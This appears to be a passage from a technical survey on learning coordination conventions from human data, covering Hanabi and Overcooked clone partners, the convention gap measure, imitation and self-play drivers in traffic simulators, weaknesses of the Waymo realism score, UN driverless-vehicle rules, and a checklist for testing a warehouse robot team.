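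A few recordings can be enough to identify a convention because a game has far fewer equilibria than policies. Suppose real drivers stay on their usual side 90% of the time. Two observations of drivers on the right then favour "keep right" over "keep left" by 9 × 9 = 81 to 1. A behaviour-cloned policy would have to learn what to do everywhere else on the map from the same two observations.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this with ten agents driving on a grid. Each agent saw only the direction of its goal and the agents nearby. It gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 runs, self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. The researchers then trained a newcomer and placed it among nine agents that already had a convention. From 20 observed actions, two per agent, the newcomer learned the correct side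 and scored almost as high as an agent that had trained with the group. An agent trained only to imitate the same 20 actions did not learn to drive competently.

Recordings can also lead self-play to a better equilibrium than it would otherwise find. In a hunting game, two agents earned 5 points each for stepping on a stag together and 1 point for stepping on a plant. Self-play alone never learned joint hunting, because an agent earns nothing for hunting unless its partner hunts too. Adding a moderate number of recorded actions from hunters often led self-play to learn it.

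The cloning term can also create equilibria that the real game lacks. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn 1 for every other agent that makes the same choice. If the data force one agent to always choose A, the other four can still settle on B. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest reducing λ during training to prevent this, although a fixed λ caused no visible problems in their experiments.

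All the groups in these experiments were artificial agents that had settled into an equilibrium, which a group of people may not have done.

### Clones as stand-ins for people

Carroll and colleagues dropped the equilibrium assumption and modelled people directly. They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver the soup. They recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens, split each kitchen's recordings in half, and cloned a player from each half. One clone served as a training partner and the other as a test partner.

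Agents trained through self-play did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the test clone. An agent that had practised with the training clone did much better with the test clone. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made them take a random action when this happened. In two of the kitchens, pairs of clones scored well below the human average.

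Other researchers adopted these clones as test partners. For example, *BCR-DRL* (2024), which describes a method for training cooperative agents, treats the *Overcooked* clones as validated by their creators. The original results don't go that far, since Carroll and colleagues found that their model predicted real people much less well than it predicted the test clone.

Some researchers still test their agents with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent and its rivals with clones, then with 73 people in two *Overcooked* kitchens. The paper's agent came first in both tests, which suggests that testing with clones can identify a clearly better partner in this game. But *Overcooked* players don't send each other messages, so there are few signals that a clone could respond to wrongly.

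Hanabi, in which players can't see their own cards, depends much more on signals. The deck has five colours with ranks from 1 to 5, and the players build a stack for each colour in rank order. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. The players lose a life when one of them plays a card that doesn't fit any stack, and the third such mistake ends the game.

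Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, created a Hanabi benchmark called AH2AC2. They cloned players from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. The plain clones were fragile. Pairs of them scored zero in 11% or 18% of games, depending on the clone, and groups of three did so in at least 66%. The researchers therefore improved the clones by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone, an approach that others use for simulated drivers. The training minimises

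(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × KL(clone ‖ improved clone),

with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. The improved clones, which the researchers call human proxies, scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games.

Anyone entering the benchmark gets 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server. The best two-player entry used no human data and averaged 21.04 points out of 25, compared with 22.76 when the proxies played together. A policy trained only to imitate the small set of games that the organisers released averaged 2.12.

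The benchmark assumes that an agent that plays well with the proxies will also play well with people. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games with real people to future work, so the evidence for this assumption is indirect. The two-player proxies choose the same move as the human player 63% of the time. When a hint is available, they give one on 45% and 48% of turns, compared with 47% for people. They also have about as much information as people do about the cards they play, scoring 0.43 and 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for people.

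Averages like these could easily miss a rare convention. In the released games, people play a card that no hint has touched in only about 1.7% of plays. If a proxy replaced all of these plays with typical ones, its score on the last measure would rise by about 0.017 × 0.44 = 0.007, which is less than the difference between the two proxies.

### Measuring a convention by its failures

Fukushima and Puphal looked for rare conventions with a measure called the convention gap, which comes from *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026). For a set of plays,

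convention gap = average predicted failure probability − actual failure rate.

The prediction uses only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see, not the partner's reasons for choosing a particular hint.

In an example from the earlier study, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. By counting the visible cards, the player works out that eight unseen cards match the hints. One is a red 2 and two are blue 4s, so the play fails with probability 5/8, or 62.5%. If a pair makes 100 plays with this risk and only 20 fail, their gap is 62.5 − 20 = 42.5 percentage points.

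Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what happened in the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A simulation of about two million plays under these conditions gave a gap of −0.01 points. But a positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap.

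Fukushima and Puphal compared people with agents trained by off-belief learning. The level-1 agent learns as if its partner's past actions had been random, so it reads hints almost literally. Each later level interprets past actions as if the level below had chosen them. The gap rises from 1.57 points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. People on hanab.live have a larger gap, 26.16, but average only 18.52 points per game, compared with 24.16 for level 5. A large gap shows that players act successfully on implied meanings, but it doesn't reliably indicate how well they play overall.

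Most of the difference between people and level 5 comes from unusual plays. Both treat a colour hint as an invitation to play the card, and on plays made straight after such a hint the gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5. People also use indirect reference, where a hint about one card points to another. In a finesse, for example, the partner plays an unhinted card from an agreed position in the hand. The literal prediction was that 69.6% of the 193 plays fitting this description would fail, but only 5.7% did. When a colour hint touched a different card from the one played, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. Such plays made up 2.64% of people's plays and 0.28% of level 5's.

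An agent that follows a good convention can also play badly with a partner that doesn't share it. When level 5 plays with level 1, it still treats colour hints as invitations to play, and 13.3% of the plays it makes straight after one fail, compared with about 1% when its partner is a copy of itself. The pair averages 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself.

### What the clones lost

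Fukushima and Puphal then tested whether cloning preserves these conventions. After registering their predictions, they trained one clone on 1,700 of the released human games and a control clone on the same amount of level-5 play, using the same network and settings. When paired with a copy of itself, the human clone scored zero in every game, and the control scored zero in 97.2% of its games. The researchers therefore had each clone play 500 games with the original level-5 agent and measured only the clone's plays.

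| Type of play | Gap for people | Gap for the human clone | 95% interval for the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, straight after a colour hint about it | 51 to 52 | 59.9 | 58.0 to 61.7 |
| Straight after a colour hint about another card | 61.3 | −5.7 | −21.6 to 12.9 |
| Straight after a rank hint about another card | 41.1 | −8.1 | −19.0 to 3.9 |
| Newest card, no hint about it | 48.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 to −24.4 |
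| Older card, no hint about it | 43.2 | −17.6 | −24.5 to −9.6 |

The clone kept the common convention, but its gap for indirect reference was indistinguishable from zero. It also did worse than the literal prediction on unhinted cards, failing on 95.5% of its plays of the newest ones when the prediction was about 63.5%. One explanation Fukushima and Puphal offer is that the clone learned to play unhinted cards without learning when people do so.

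The control clone largely kept level 5's profile, and its gaps across types of play had a correlation of 0.929 with the original agent's. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the method can preserve conventions and that the human clone's losses depend on how rare a play is in the training data. Unhinted newest cards and unhinted older cards each account for only about 1% of plays in the released games.

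The control also did poorly on a rare play. Level 5's gap on unhinted newest cards is 23.5 points, but its clone's was 2.6 (interval −11.2 to 16.7). This supports the explanation based on rarity and shows that the overall correlation can be high even when a rare convention is lost.

### When the partner doesn't share the convention

The comparison between people and their clone has a weakness, because the people played with other people and the clone played with level 5. Suppose level 5 hints at one card and means only that card. A clone that had learned the finesse perfectly might respond by playing a different card and fail. So a gap near or below zero could mean that the clone had lost the convention, or that it had used the convention with a partner who didn't share it. The control can't distinguish these explanations, because it played with the agent whose conventions it had copied.

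Real people have a similar problem with artificial partners. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games in which 228 people played with one of three programs. When these people played unhinted cards, they failed 84.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 72.2%, a gap of −12.2 points. Human pairs on hanab.live had a gap of +46.2 points on such cards. The two groups may have known different conventions, but the result shows that a negative gap on these plays can occur without a faulty clone.

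The choice of program also made a large difference to how often people failed.

| Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

Full and Intentional choose each hint to prompt a particular action from the person, while Outer gives informative hints without accounting for how the person will respond. People took similar risks with all three programs but failed about twice as often with Outer. Their gaps were also smaller with Outer when the researchers compared the same people's games with different partners. A person who reads intentions into a machine's signals can therefore be harmed even if every signal is literally true.

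Testing the human clone with partners who use finesses would show whether it had lost the convention. Until then, a developer should be careful about using such a clone to evaluate other agents. If the clone can't use finesses, an agent that correctly learned them from people could lose points for using them, while an agent that never gives or understands one would lose little. The evaluation might therefore favour the agent that is worse with people.

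### Whether more games would help

Fukushima and Puphal trained further clones of level 5 on larger amounts of data.

| Games used for training | Correlation with level 5's profile |
|---|---|
| 1,858 | 0.842 |
| 5,000 | 0.916 |
| 20,000 | 0.967 |

With 20,000 games, the clone's overall gap was 21.22 points, close to level 5's 21.68. The series doesn't show how many games a clone would need to learn the finesse, because level 5 rarely uses indirect reference and there was no such series for the human clone.

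The human clone probably had few examples of the convention to learn from. In 1,752 of the released games, people played an unhinted card straight after a hint about another card 229 times, or about once every eight games. At that rate, the clone's 1,700 training games would contain about 220 examples among roughly 110,000 moves. The 101,096 two-player games used to train the AH2AC2 proxies would contain about 13,000 if the rate is similar. The proxies may well have learned the convention, but Fukushima and Puphal didn't test them.

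The self-play stage could still weaken a rare convention. Suppose the original clone makes a finesse play in 80% of the situations that call for one, and self-play reduces this to 20%. The KL divergence in those situations is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln ¼ = 0.83, but if they arise once in 500 moves, they add only 0.0017 to the average penalty. A developer who wants to keep such a convention would need to check it separately or give those situations extra weight.

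The choice of games matters as well as their number. The released games all have scores of at least 13, and 1.7% of the plays in them are of unhinted cards, compared with 5.4% in the hanab.live games without this filter. Keeping only high-scoring games therefore removes most of these risky plays, including many that succeeded.

These players also learn their conventions from their community. Even those who had played together only once in the dataset, and appeared in few other games, had a gap of 22.1 points, so they seem to have known the conventions before they played together. Casual players may use fewer rare conventions, or each pair may have its own conventions. A dataset from many such pairs could be large and still contain very few examples of any one pair's habits.

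When a community has written down its conventions, a developer can use the text as well as the recordings. Dizdarević and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025. Adding a description of the community's conventions to the model's instructions raised its average score with the two-player proxies from 5.43 to 9.91. That is still far below the best entry's score, but the result comes from only 100 games, and today's models are much stronger.

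### Adapting to the partner at hand

An agent can also learn to recognise its partner's convention while they interact. Zhang, Liang and colleagues first train a varied population of agents by self-play in many randomly generated kitchens, keeping some half-trained versions as less skilled partners. They then train one new agent with the whole population. This agent must also predict what the game will look like after each move, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner.

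Training in varied surroundings alone was not enough to prepare agents for new partners. In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped with new positions, but when the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners.

The partners in this population already have settled habits. *ConventionPlay* adds partners that can switch between some conventions but not all. Training has three stages:

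1. Train a population by self-play and have every member play with every other. Members that get similar results with the same partners count as following one convention.
2. Choose random subsets of these conventions. For each subset, train a partner that can adapt to any convention in it.
3. Train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptable partners.

The final agent learns to try a better convention first and give way if the partner doesn't follow. The table shows results for tasks in which every convention has a different value. Higher scores are better, and "best rival" is the highest-scoring alternative in each case.

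| Task | Best rival, fixed partner | *ConventionPlay*, fixed partner | Best rival, adaptable partner | *ConventionPlay*, adaptable partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the same action | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Sharing tools to build an object | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The largest gain came in the tool-sharing task, where other agents often waited for each other to commit. All the partners were artificial, so the results don't show whether people would follow such an agent's lead or find it annoying.

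An agent like this also needs to have seen the right conventions in training. The off-belief agents almost never use a finesse, and a population trained by self-play might not include any agents that do. The agent would then have to learn the convention from human recordings, which brings back the problem of rare examples.

Trying out conventions on a partner can also delay coordination. With a partner fixed on the least valuable convention, *ConventionPlay* made mismatched choices for three to six steps, while most rivals matched the partner within one to three. A few mismatches in a 20-round game only lose some points, but a single mismatch between two cars approaching each other on a narrow road can cause a collision. An automated car would therefore have to do any such testing while both cars still had room to stop.

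## Imitated drivers in traffic simulation

Developers prefer to test in a simulator, rather than on a road, whether an automated car can cope with a driver who won't give way. Simulated tests are cheap and fast, and Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that they reduce the need to put risky software on real vehicles. Developers also train cars in these simulators. Testing and training both need simulated road users, and the results depend on how those road users behave.

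The simplest way to get them is log replay, in which every other vehicle repeats the path it took in a recording, whatever the tested car does. Replayed drivers can't respond to the tested car, so Montali and colleagues warn that they seem far more aggressive than real ones. Rule-based drivers err in the other direction. The usual kind follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets

acceleration = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²],

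where *v* is the driver's speed, *v*₀ the speed it would like, *s* the gap to the car ahead and *s*\* the gap it wants. The constants *a* and δ set how briskly it accelerates. If another car cuts in and leaves half the wanted gap, the last term is 4, so the driver brakes at least three times as hard as it ever accelerates. It is never distracted and never refuses to make room.

An invented example shows the damage each kind of traffic can do. Two automated cars each merge 1,000 times in front of another driver. The pushy car leaves so little room that the other driver must brake hard, and 98% of real drivers do so in time. The careful car leaves enough room that the other driver only has to ease off the accelerator, which every real driver does.

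| Collisions in 1,000 merges | Real drivers | Traffic that always yields | Traffic that never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy car | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Careful car | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Testers can distinguish a pushy car from a careful one in simulation only if the simulated drivers around it yield about as often as people do. If those drivers always yield, a pushy car looks safe, and if they never yield, even a careful car looks dangerous. Developers therefore train simulated drivers on recordings of real traffic.

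### A penalty for driving unlike people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first trained a plain clone on 200 nine-second scenes (30 minutes of driving) from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The clone chose among 651 combinations of steering and acceleration, and it predicted the recorded choice 97–99% of the time. But a scene has 80 steps, so a driver with an independent 98% chance of matching the recording at each step would get through only 20% of scenes without a mismatch. Errors also compound, as they do for any clone. When copies of the clone drove every vehicle in 10,000 unseen scenes, 14.1% of the vehicles collided.

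Self-play without human data produced better drivers, but their habits were unfamiliar. Each car received a reward for reaching its destination, so nothing in the training favoured driving on the side of the road people use or keeping the distance people keep from the car ahead. A car that always meets copies of itself can also pass closer to them than a person would find comfortable.

The remedy was to keep self-play and add a penalty for departing from the clone. The penalty was a KL divergence with weight λ, as Dizdarević and colleagues later used for their Hanabi proxies. The divergence is large when the clone often takes an action that the policy rarely takes. If the clone gives way at a certain kind of merge 90% of the time, the divergence there is 0.04 for a policy that gives way 80% of the time and 1.76 for one that gives way 10% of the time. The penalty therefore allows small departures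 but strongly discourages reversing the clone's habits. With λ = 0.06, the cars' average distance from the recorded paths in the training scenes fell from 1.32 to 0.54, while the share reaching their destinations fell by about 1%.

The researchers tested each method on the unseen scenes both with copies of its driver controlling every vehicle and with one copy controlling a randomly chosen vehicle while the others replayed their recorded motion.

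| Method | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed drivers | Destinations reached among replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44% |
| Self-play without human data | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76% |

When the partners changed, the collision rate tripled for the policy trained without human data and roughly doubled, from a lower starting point, for the penalised policy. The clone's collision rate among replayed drivers looks as good as the penalised policy's, but the clone left the road in 19% of cases, compared with 9% for the penalised policy. The simulator removes cars that leave the road, which gives them less time to collide with anyone.

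### What replay counts as a collision

Replay inflates collisions for any car that drives at a different pace from the person it replaces, because the replayed drivers don't react to it. Suppose a recorded car drove at 10 metres per second, with another car 12 metres behind it at the same speed. If the tested car replaces the first car and drives at 8 metres per second, the replayed follower gains 2 metres every second and hits it after 6 seconds. A real follower would have slowed down, so a collision rate of 27.3% among replayed drivers doesn't mean that 27.3% of encounters with people would end in a crash.

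Replay can also hide danger. If the car behind braked in the recording to let the original driver in, it brakes at the same moment in the replay, however aggressively the tested car merges. Replay results are most useful for comparing methods on the same scenes, but even then they penalise some driving styles more than others.

A policy can also adapt to replayed drivers. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained some penalised policies directly against the replays and concluded that self-play training worked better. The self-play policies reached their destinations more often, at 76% against 73%, but the policies trained against replays had a lower collision rate in the replay test, at 11.4% against 14.7%, perhaps because they had learned to dodge cars that never react.

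### Half an hour of driving and 63 simulated years

A slow simulator limited the 2024 experiment to 140 million steps of self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried the same idea with 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The run took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They used a simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. To train the clone, they used different amounts of recorded driving, ranging from 10 minutes to 30 hours.

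They compared their method with SMART, an imitation model that predicts each vehicle's next half-second of movement much as a language model predicts the next word. They also fine-tuned SMART in closed loop for this test. The table gives percentages for 10,000 held-out scenes. In the replay columns, the policy drives only the car that made the recording, and an at-fault collision is one that this car caused.

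| Method | Recorded driving used | Any collision, among copies | Any collision, in replay | At-fault collision, in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 9.5 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Self-play | None | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

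Half an hour of recorded driving cut at-fault collisions to a third of the rate for plain self-play. Total collisions fell much less, from 2.7% to 2.0%, and the reported margins of error overlap. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, probably because the penalised cars were slower. They took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the others, so replayed followers had more chances to run into them. Real followers would usually brake, which is a reason to count only at-fault collisions, but much of the threefold reduction comes from that choice.

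The collision rates among replayed drivers, 14.7% in 2024 and 2.0% in 2026, aren't directly comparable. The later study used a different simulator, punished collisions directly, and tested the recording car, whose track is the most accurate, instead of a random vehicle. Both studies also took their "human" driving from the recording car. That car was an automated vehicle and may have been driving itself part of the time, so the penalty for departing from its recorded driving may pull policies partly towards another company's software.

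The penalty made crashes milder as well as rarer. Plain self-play caused 213 at-fault collisions, and in 23.3% of them the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely. With the penalty there were 62 collisions, and 2.0% were that severe. That is about 50 severe crashes against one. (The paper also gives a mean speed change of 2.10 metres per second for plain self-play, which can't be right if the shares are, since they imply at least 2.4.)

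Close interactions remained difficult. On the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate of the penalised policies rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%, or four to six collisions if each scene ran once. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable because a replayed car cut in too abruptly for anyone to respond. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that replays and IDM drivers are only substitutes for people, and that it is unknown how well the results apply to real roads.

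### Changing the traffic changes the winner

A policy that has adapted to one kind of simulated driver will score too well when tested with that kind. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, built a benchmark to expose this. It tests each planner, the program that drives the tested car, in eight kinds of traffic. Four are IDM drivers, replays, SMART and self-play drivers. Three more come from a single network that takes its reward weights as an input, so the researchers can make it aggressive, normal or cautious. The eighth mixes those three.

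The planners drove in 1,000 busy Waymo scenes, chosen for their crossing paths, near misses and required turns or lane changes. A planner scores zero on a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its destination. Otherwise its score, out of 100, depends on comfort and lane-keeping.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replay | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
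| Self-play | 59.5 | 45.1 | 47.2 | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| SMART | 33.8 | 28.1 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 10.0 |
| Rule-based (PDM) | 29.2 | 24.1 | 30.4 | 20.7 | 8.4 |
| PDM with self-play as backup | 74.0 | 57.1 | 62.9 | 52.4 | 39.1 |

The self-play planner scores four times as high as SMART in cautious traffic but about the same in replays, so a developer who tested only with replays would miss the difference.

The self-play planner drove best in traffic with drivers trained the same way. Over 100 billion training steps, its at-fault collision rate stayed near zero in self-play traffic and about ten times higher in IDM traffic, with no steady improvement. A richer reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap.

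Planners can also fail in traffic that yields. The rule-based planner can't change lanes, so it gets stuck behind cautious drivers who hesitate. SMART caused more collisions among cautious and IDM drivers than among others, which Distelzweig and colleagues attribute to a poor model of drivers who give way. None of the planners they tested was trained with a penalty for departing from human driving, so it is still unknown whether half an hour of recordings would also help in all eight kinds of traffic.

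### Better imitation, and no imitation

Cloned drivers fail partly because the recordings leave out things the real drivers saw. Driving datasets usually reduce a scene to boxes for the vehicles and lines for the road. In such data, a driver who slows for a blind corner seems to slow for no reason, which is another example of the problem of unlogged signals.

*AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) restores some of the missing information using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. One model learns from unlabelled lidar scans to predict which parts of the space around the car will soon be occupied. A diffusion model uses those predictions to generate the movements of all the vehicles together. The whole system trains by imitation, with no reward.

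On the nuPlan driving dataset, AutoWorld had a collision rate of 8.1%, compared with 23.8% for the best alternative. The gain was largest in scenes where much was hidden from view. In those scenes, a diffusion model that used only boxes and lines had a collision rate of 58.0%, one that also received raw lidar scans had 42.7%, and AutoWorld had 14.6%. When separate planners drove the tested car, its collision rate with the simulated traffic was 10.5% with a rule-based planner and 13.1% with a learned one. This test is closer to how developers would use the simulator, though the figures don't show which side caused the collisions.

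By contrast, *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) used no demonstrations. Its drivers learn by self-play on real road maps, which the simulator fills with parked cars, construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. Each driver's reward weights, acceleration and steering limits vary from one episode to the next, so the policy encounters many driving styles even though most of the other drivers run the same policy. The next table compares simulated vehicles driving among themselves in a filtered set of Waymo scenes. A higher realism score means they drive more like the recorded vehicles.

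| Method | Use of recorded driving | Realism score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Trained on it | 0.720 | 17.0% |
| SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning (CAT-K) | Trained on it | 0.766 | 6.0% |
| Self-play with a penalty (2024 method) | Through a clone | 0.716 | 4.4% |
| Self-play with a penalty (SPACeR) | Through a larger imitation model | 0.741 | 3.6% |
| Plain self-play | None | 0.710 | 3.8% |
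| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.6% |

The 2024 penalty reduced collisions in the original study but not in this test. However, it had helped most with replayed drivers, which this test doesn't include. These rates also can't be compared with AutoWorld's, which come from a different dataset and different methods of starting and scoring a scene.

TerraZero's low collision rate came partly from hand-written reward terms for lane direction, lane position, comfort and other aspects of good driving, in addition to the reward for reaching a destination. Human knowledge therefore entered through the rules instead of the recordings. This works well for conventions that a map contains. A policy trained only in US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where people drive on the left, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. The map shows which way each lane runs, so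 the policy needs no demonstration of which side to use, but the map doesn't show how small a gap a local driver will tolerate before refusing to make room.

As a planner, TerraZero scored 94.2 out of 100 on nuPlan's standard test, the highest among the planners compared. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that lane-following and simple collision checks are almost enough to solve that test. TerraZero's score of 70.9 on InterPlan, which adds accidents, roadworks and jaywalkers, is stronger evidence of its planning ability, since the best earlier planner scored 63.7.

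A simulated driver that almost never crashes may be poor for testing another car, because it may compensate for that car's mistakes. Montali and colleagues raise a related concern about methods that generate many futures and discard those with collisions. Some of the discarded collisions would have been the tested car's fault, so the car looks safer than it is.

### What the realism score measures

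The realism scores above come from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for simulated road users. It works as follows:

1. The simulator receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and generates the next 8 seconds 32 times, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
2. The benchmark takes nine measurements of each road user. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration and the equivalents for turning. Three describe interaction: distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision occurs. Two describe position: distance to the road edge, and whether the road user leaves the road.
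3. For each measurement, it sorts the simulated values into a histogram and looks up how much probability the histogram gives to what really happened.
4. It combines these probabilities into one score for the scene, then averages over all scenes.

Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score for one scene as

Σ_d *w*_d × (geometric mean of *P*_d(recorded value)),

where *d* runs over the measurements and *w*_d is the weight of each. The geometric mean covers every road user and moment in the scene. If the histogram gives the recorded speed a probability of 0.4 at half of the moments and 0.1 at the other half, the speed measurement scores √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2.

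Even a perfect copy of the recording scores well below 1, because the histogram pools speeds from the whole 8 seconds. Montali and colleagues found that the recordings scored 0.722 in 2023, when the best entry scored 0.645. The weights have since changed, and Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists a traffic-light measurement among the 2025 additions, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

None of the nine measurements records who gave way. The three driving styles in the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues show this most clearly. In the busy scenes, the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers had nearly identical realism scores of 0.68, 0.69 and 0.68, yet the rule-based planner scored 20.8 among the aggressive drivers, 14.0 among the normal ones and 8.4 among the cautious ones. A developer who chose traffic by realism score would have no reason to prefer one style, but the choice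 could change the planner's score by more than a factor of two.

Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, examines the score in detail. Collisions and leaving the road now each carry a quarter of the weight. When the simulated runs were perfect copies of recorded scenes, adding one collision to every run lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding many collisions to a single run made almost no difference after the first, because the score depends only on whether a run contains a collision. The score also doesn't account for timing. A driver who brakes a second late can spend exactly as long at each speed as one who brakes in time, and so get the same score for speed.

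Averaging over scenes hides failures in rare situations, even when the simulated driver fails every time. Suppose one scene in 1,000 requires a driver to yield in an unusual way, and the simulated driver always gets it wrong and crashes. If the crash lowers that scene's score by 0.25, as in Cornelisse's experiment, the average falls by 0.00025. AutoWorld led the next-best imitation method by 0.0013 on the 2025 version of the score, about five times that drop, so it could fail in every such scene and still lead.

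A simulator can even raise its average score by leaving out something rare. Suppose 1% of real drivers crash in a certain kind of scene and nothing beforehand shows which ones will. A faithful simulator crashes in 1% of its runs, so its expected score for the collision measurement is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.980. A simulator that never crashes gets 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.990. This problem is specific to yes-or-no measurements. On the overall score, Montali and colleagues found that varied runs did 11% better than 32 identical ones.

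Errors in the data also cause problems. Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded paths in 5,000 scenes contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. The dataset shows ordinary driving, so nearly all of these collisions must be labelling errors, such as boxes drawn slightly too large. A driver that copied the recordings exactly but never crashed or left the road would score only 0.72, near the bottom of the leaderboard. Ahmadi and colleagues use the score as a reward for fine-tuning simulated drivers, which risks teaching the drivers to reproduce such errors.

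A realistic simulated driver can also be less capable. In the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART scored highest on realism, at 0.755, compared with 0.725 for self-play with half an hour of recordings and 0.680 for plain self-play. But it caused more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the policy with the penalty. Cornelisse recommends scoring safety separately from realism and measuring coordination directly, for example by how small a gap drivers accept and how often they yield.

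### What regulators ask of a simulation

Manufacturers now need to show regulators that their simulations are credible. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

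The rules take the form of a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a draft of the Global Technical Regulation, which sets no explicit performance scores and combines evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Track and road tests can reveal some errors in a simulation, because the same car can attempt the same merge in all three settings. A proposed amendment of 10 June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools is meant to cover and to identify its limitations. The accompanying draft guidance, also summarised there, includes frameworks for judging credibility.

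These accounts cover tools and test environments in general and leave open whether a manufacturer must show that simulated road users behave like people. A duty to state limitations would reasonably extend to simulated drivers, since they are part of the tools. But a manufacturer could meet general credibility criteria with accurate models of brakes, tyres and sensors and still test among simulated drivers who always make room. Evidence on this point would have to compare how often real and simulated drivers yield at the same gaps, which a realism score doesn't do.

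## Deciding whether a learned team is safe to deploy

A developer with a realistic simulator or a good test track still has to decide what to test there. Suppose an operator plans to run eight learned robots in warehouse aisles where people also walk. Seven steps, in this order, cover the main ways in which their coordination can go wrong:

1. State the use and the harm. Write down how many robots will run, who else will be in the aisles and what counts as a failure. Include blocked aisles and harm to outsiders, because a count of collisions misses both.
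2. Run the whole team in closed loop from random starting positions. Role errors show up as two robots going for one pallet while another pallet waits. Compounding errors show up as paths that drift further from the recorded ones as the run goes on.
3. Swap in partners that trained separately on the same recordings. If the team settled on a private convention during training, its robots will do well with their own team-mates and clash with the newcomers.
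4. Force each mode. Have a scripted partner commit to the left, then to the right. A robot that has collapsed to one mode sticks to its usual side and blocks the partner, and one that averages the modes heads for the middle.
5. Make one robot stop, react late or take an unplanned route. If the team never learned how to respond, the others queue behind that robot, run into it or leave its work undone. If the robots have different owners, also measure what the deviating robot gains, since a large gain means a large regret gap.
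6. Hide, delay or distort what the robots observe of each other. If nothing changes, they were following separate habits and not reacting to each other. If a half-second delay causes collisions, the team depends on timing that a real network may not provide.
7. Test rare situations separately. A convention that cloning has lost shows up as a high failure rate in one kind of scene, while the average barely moves.

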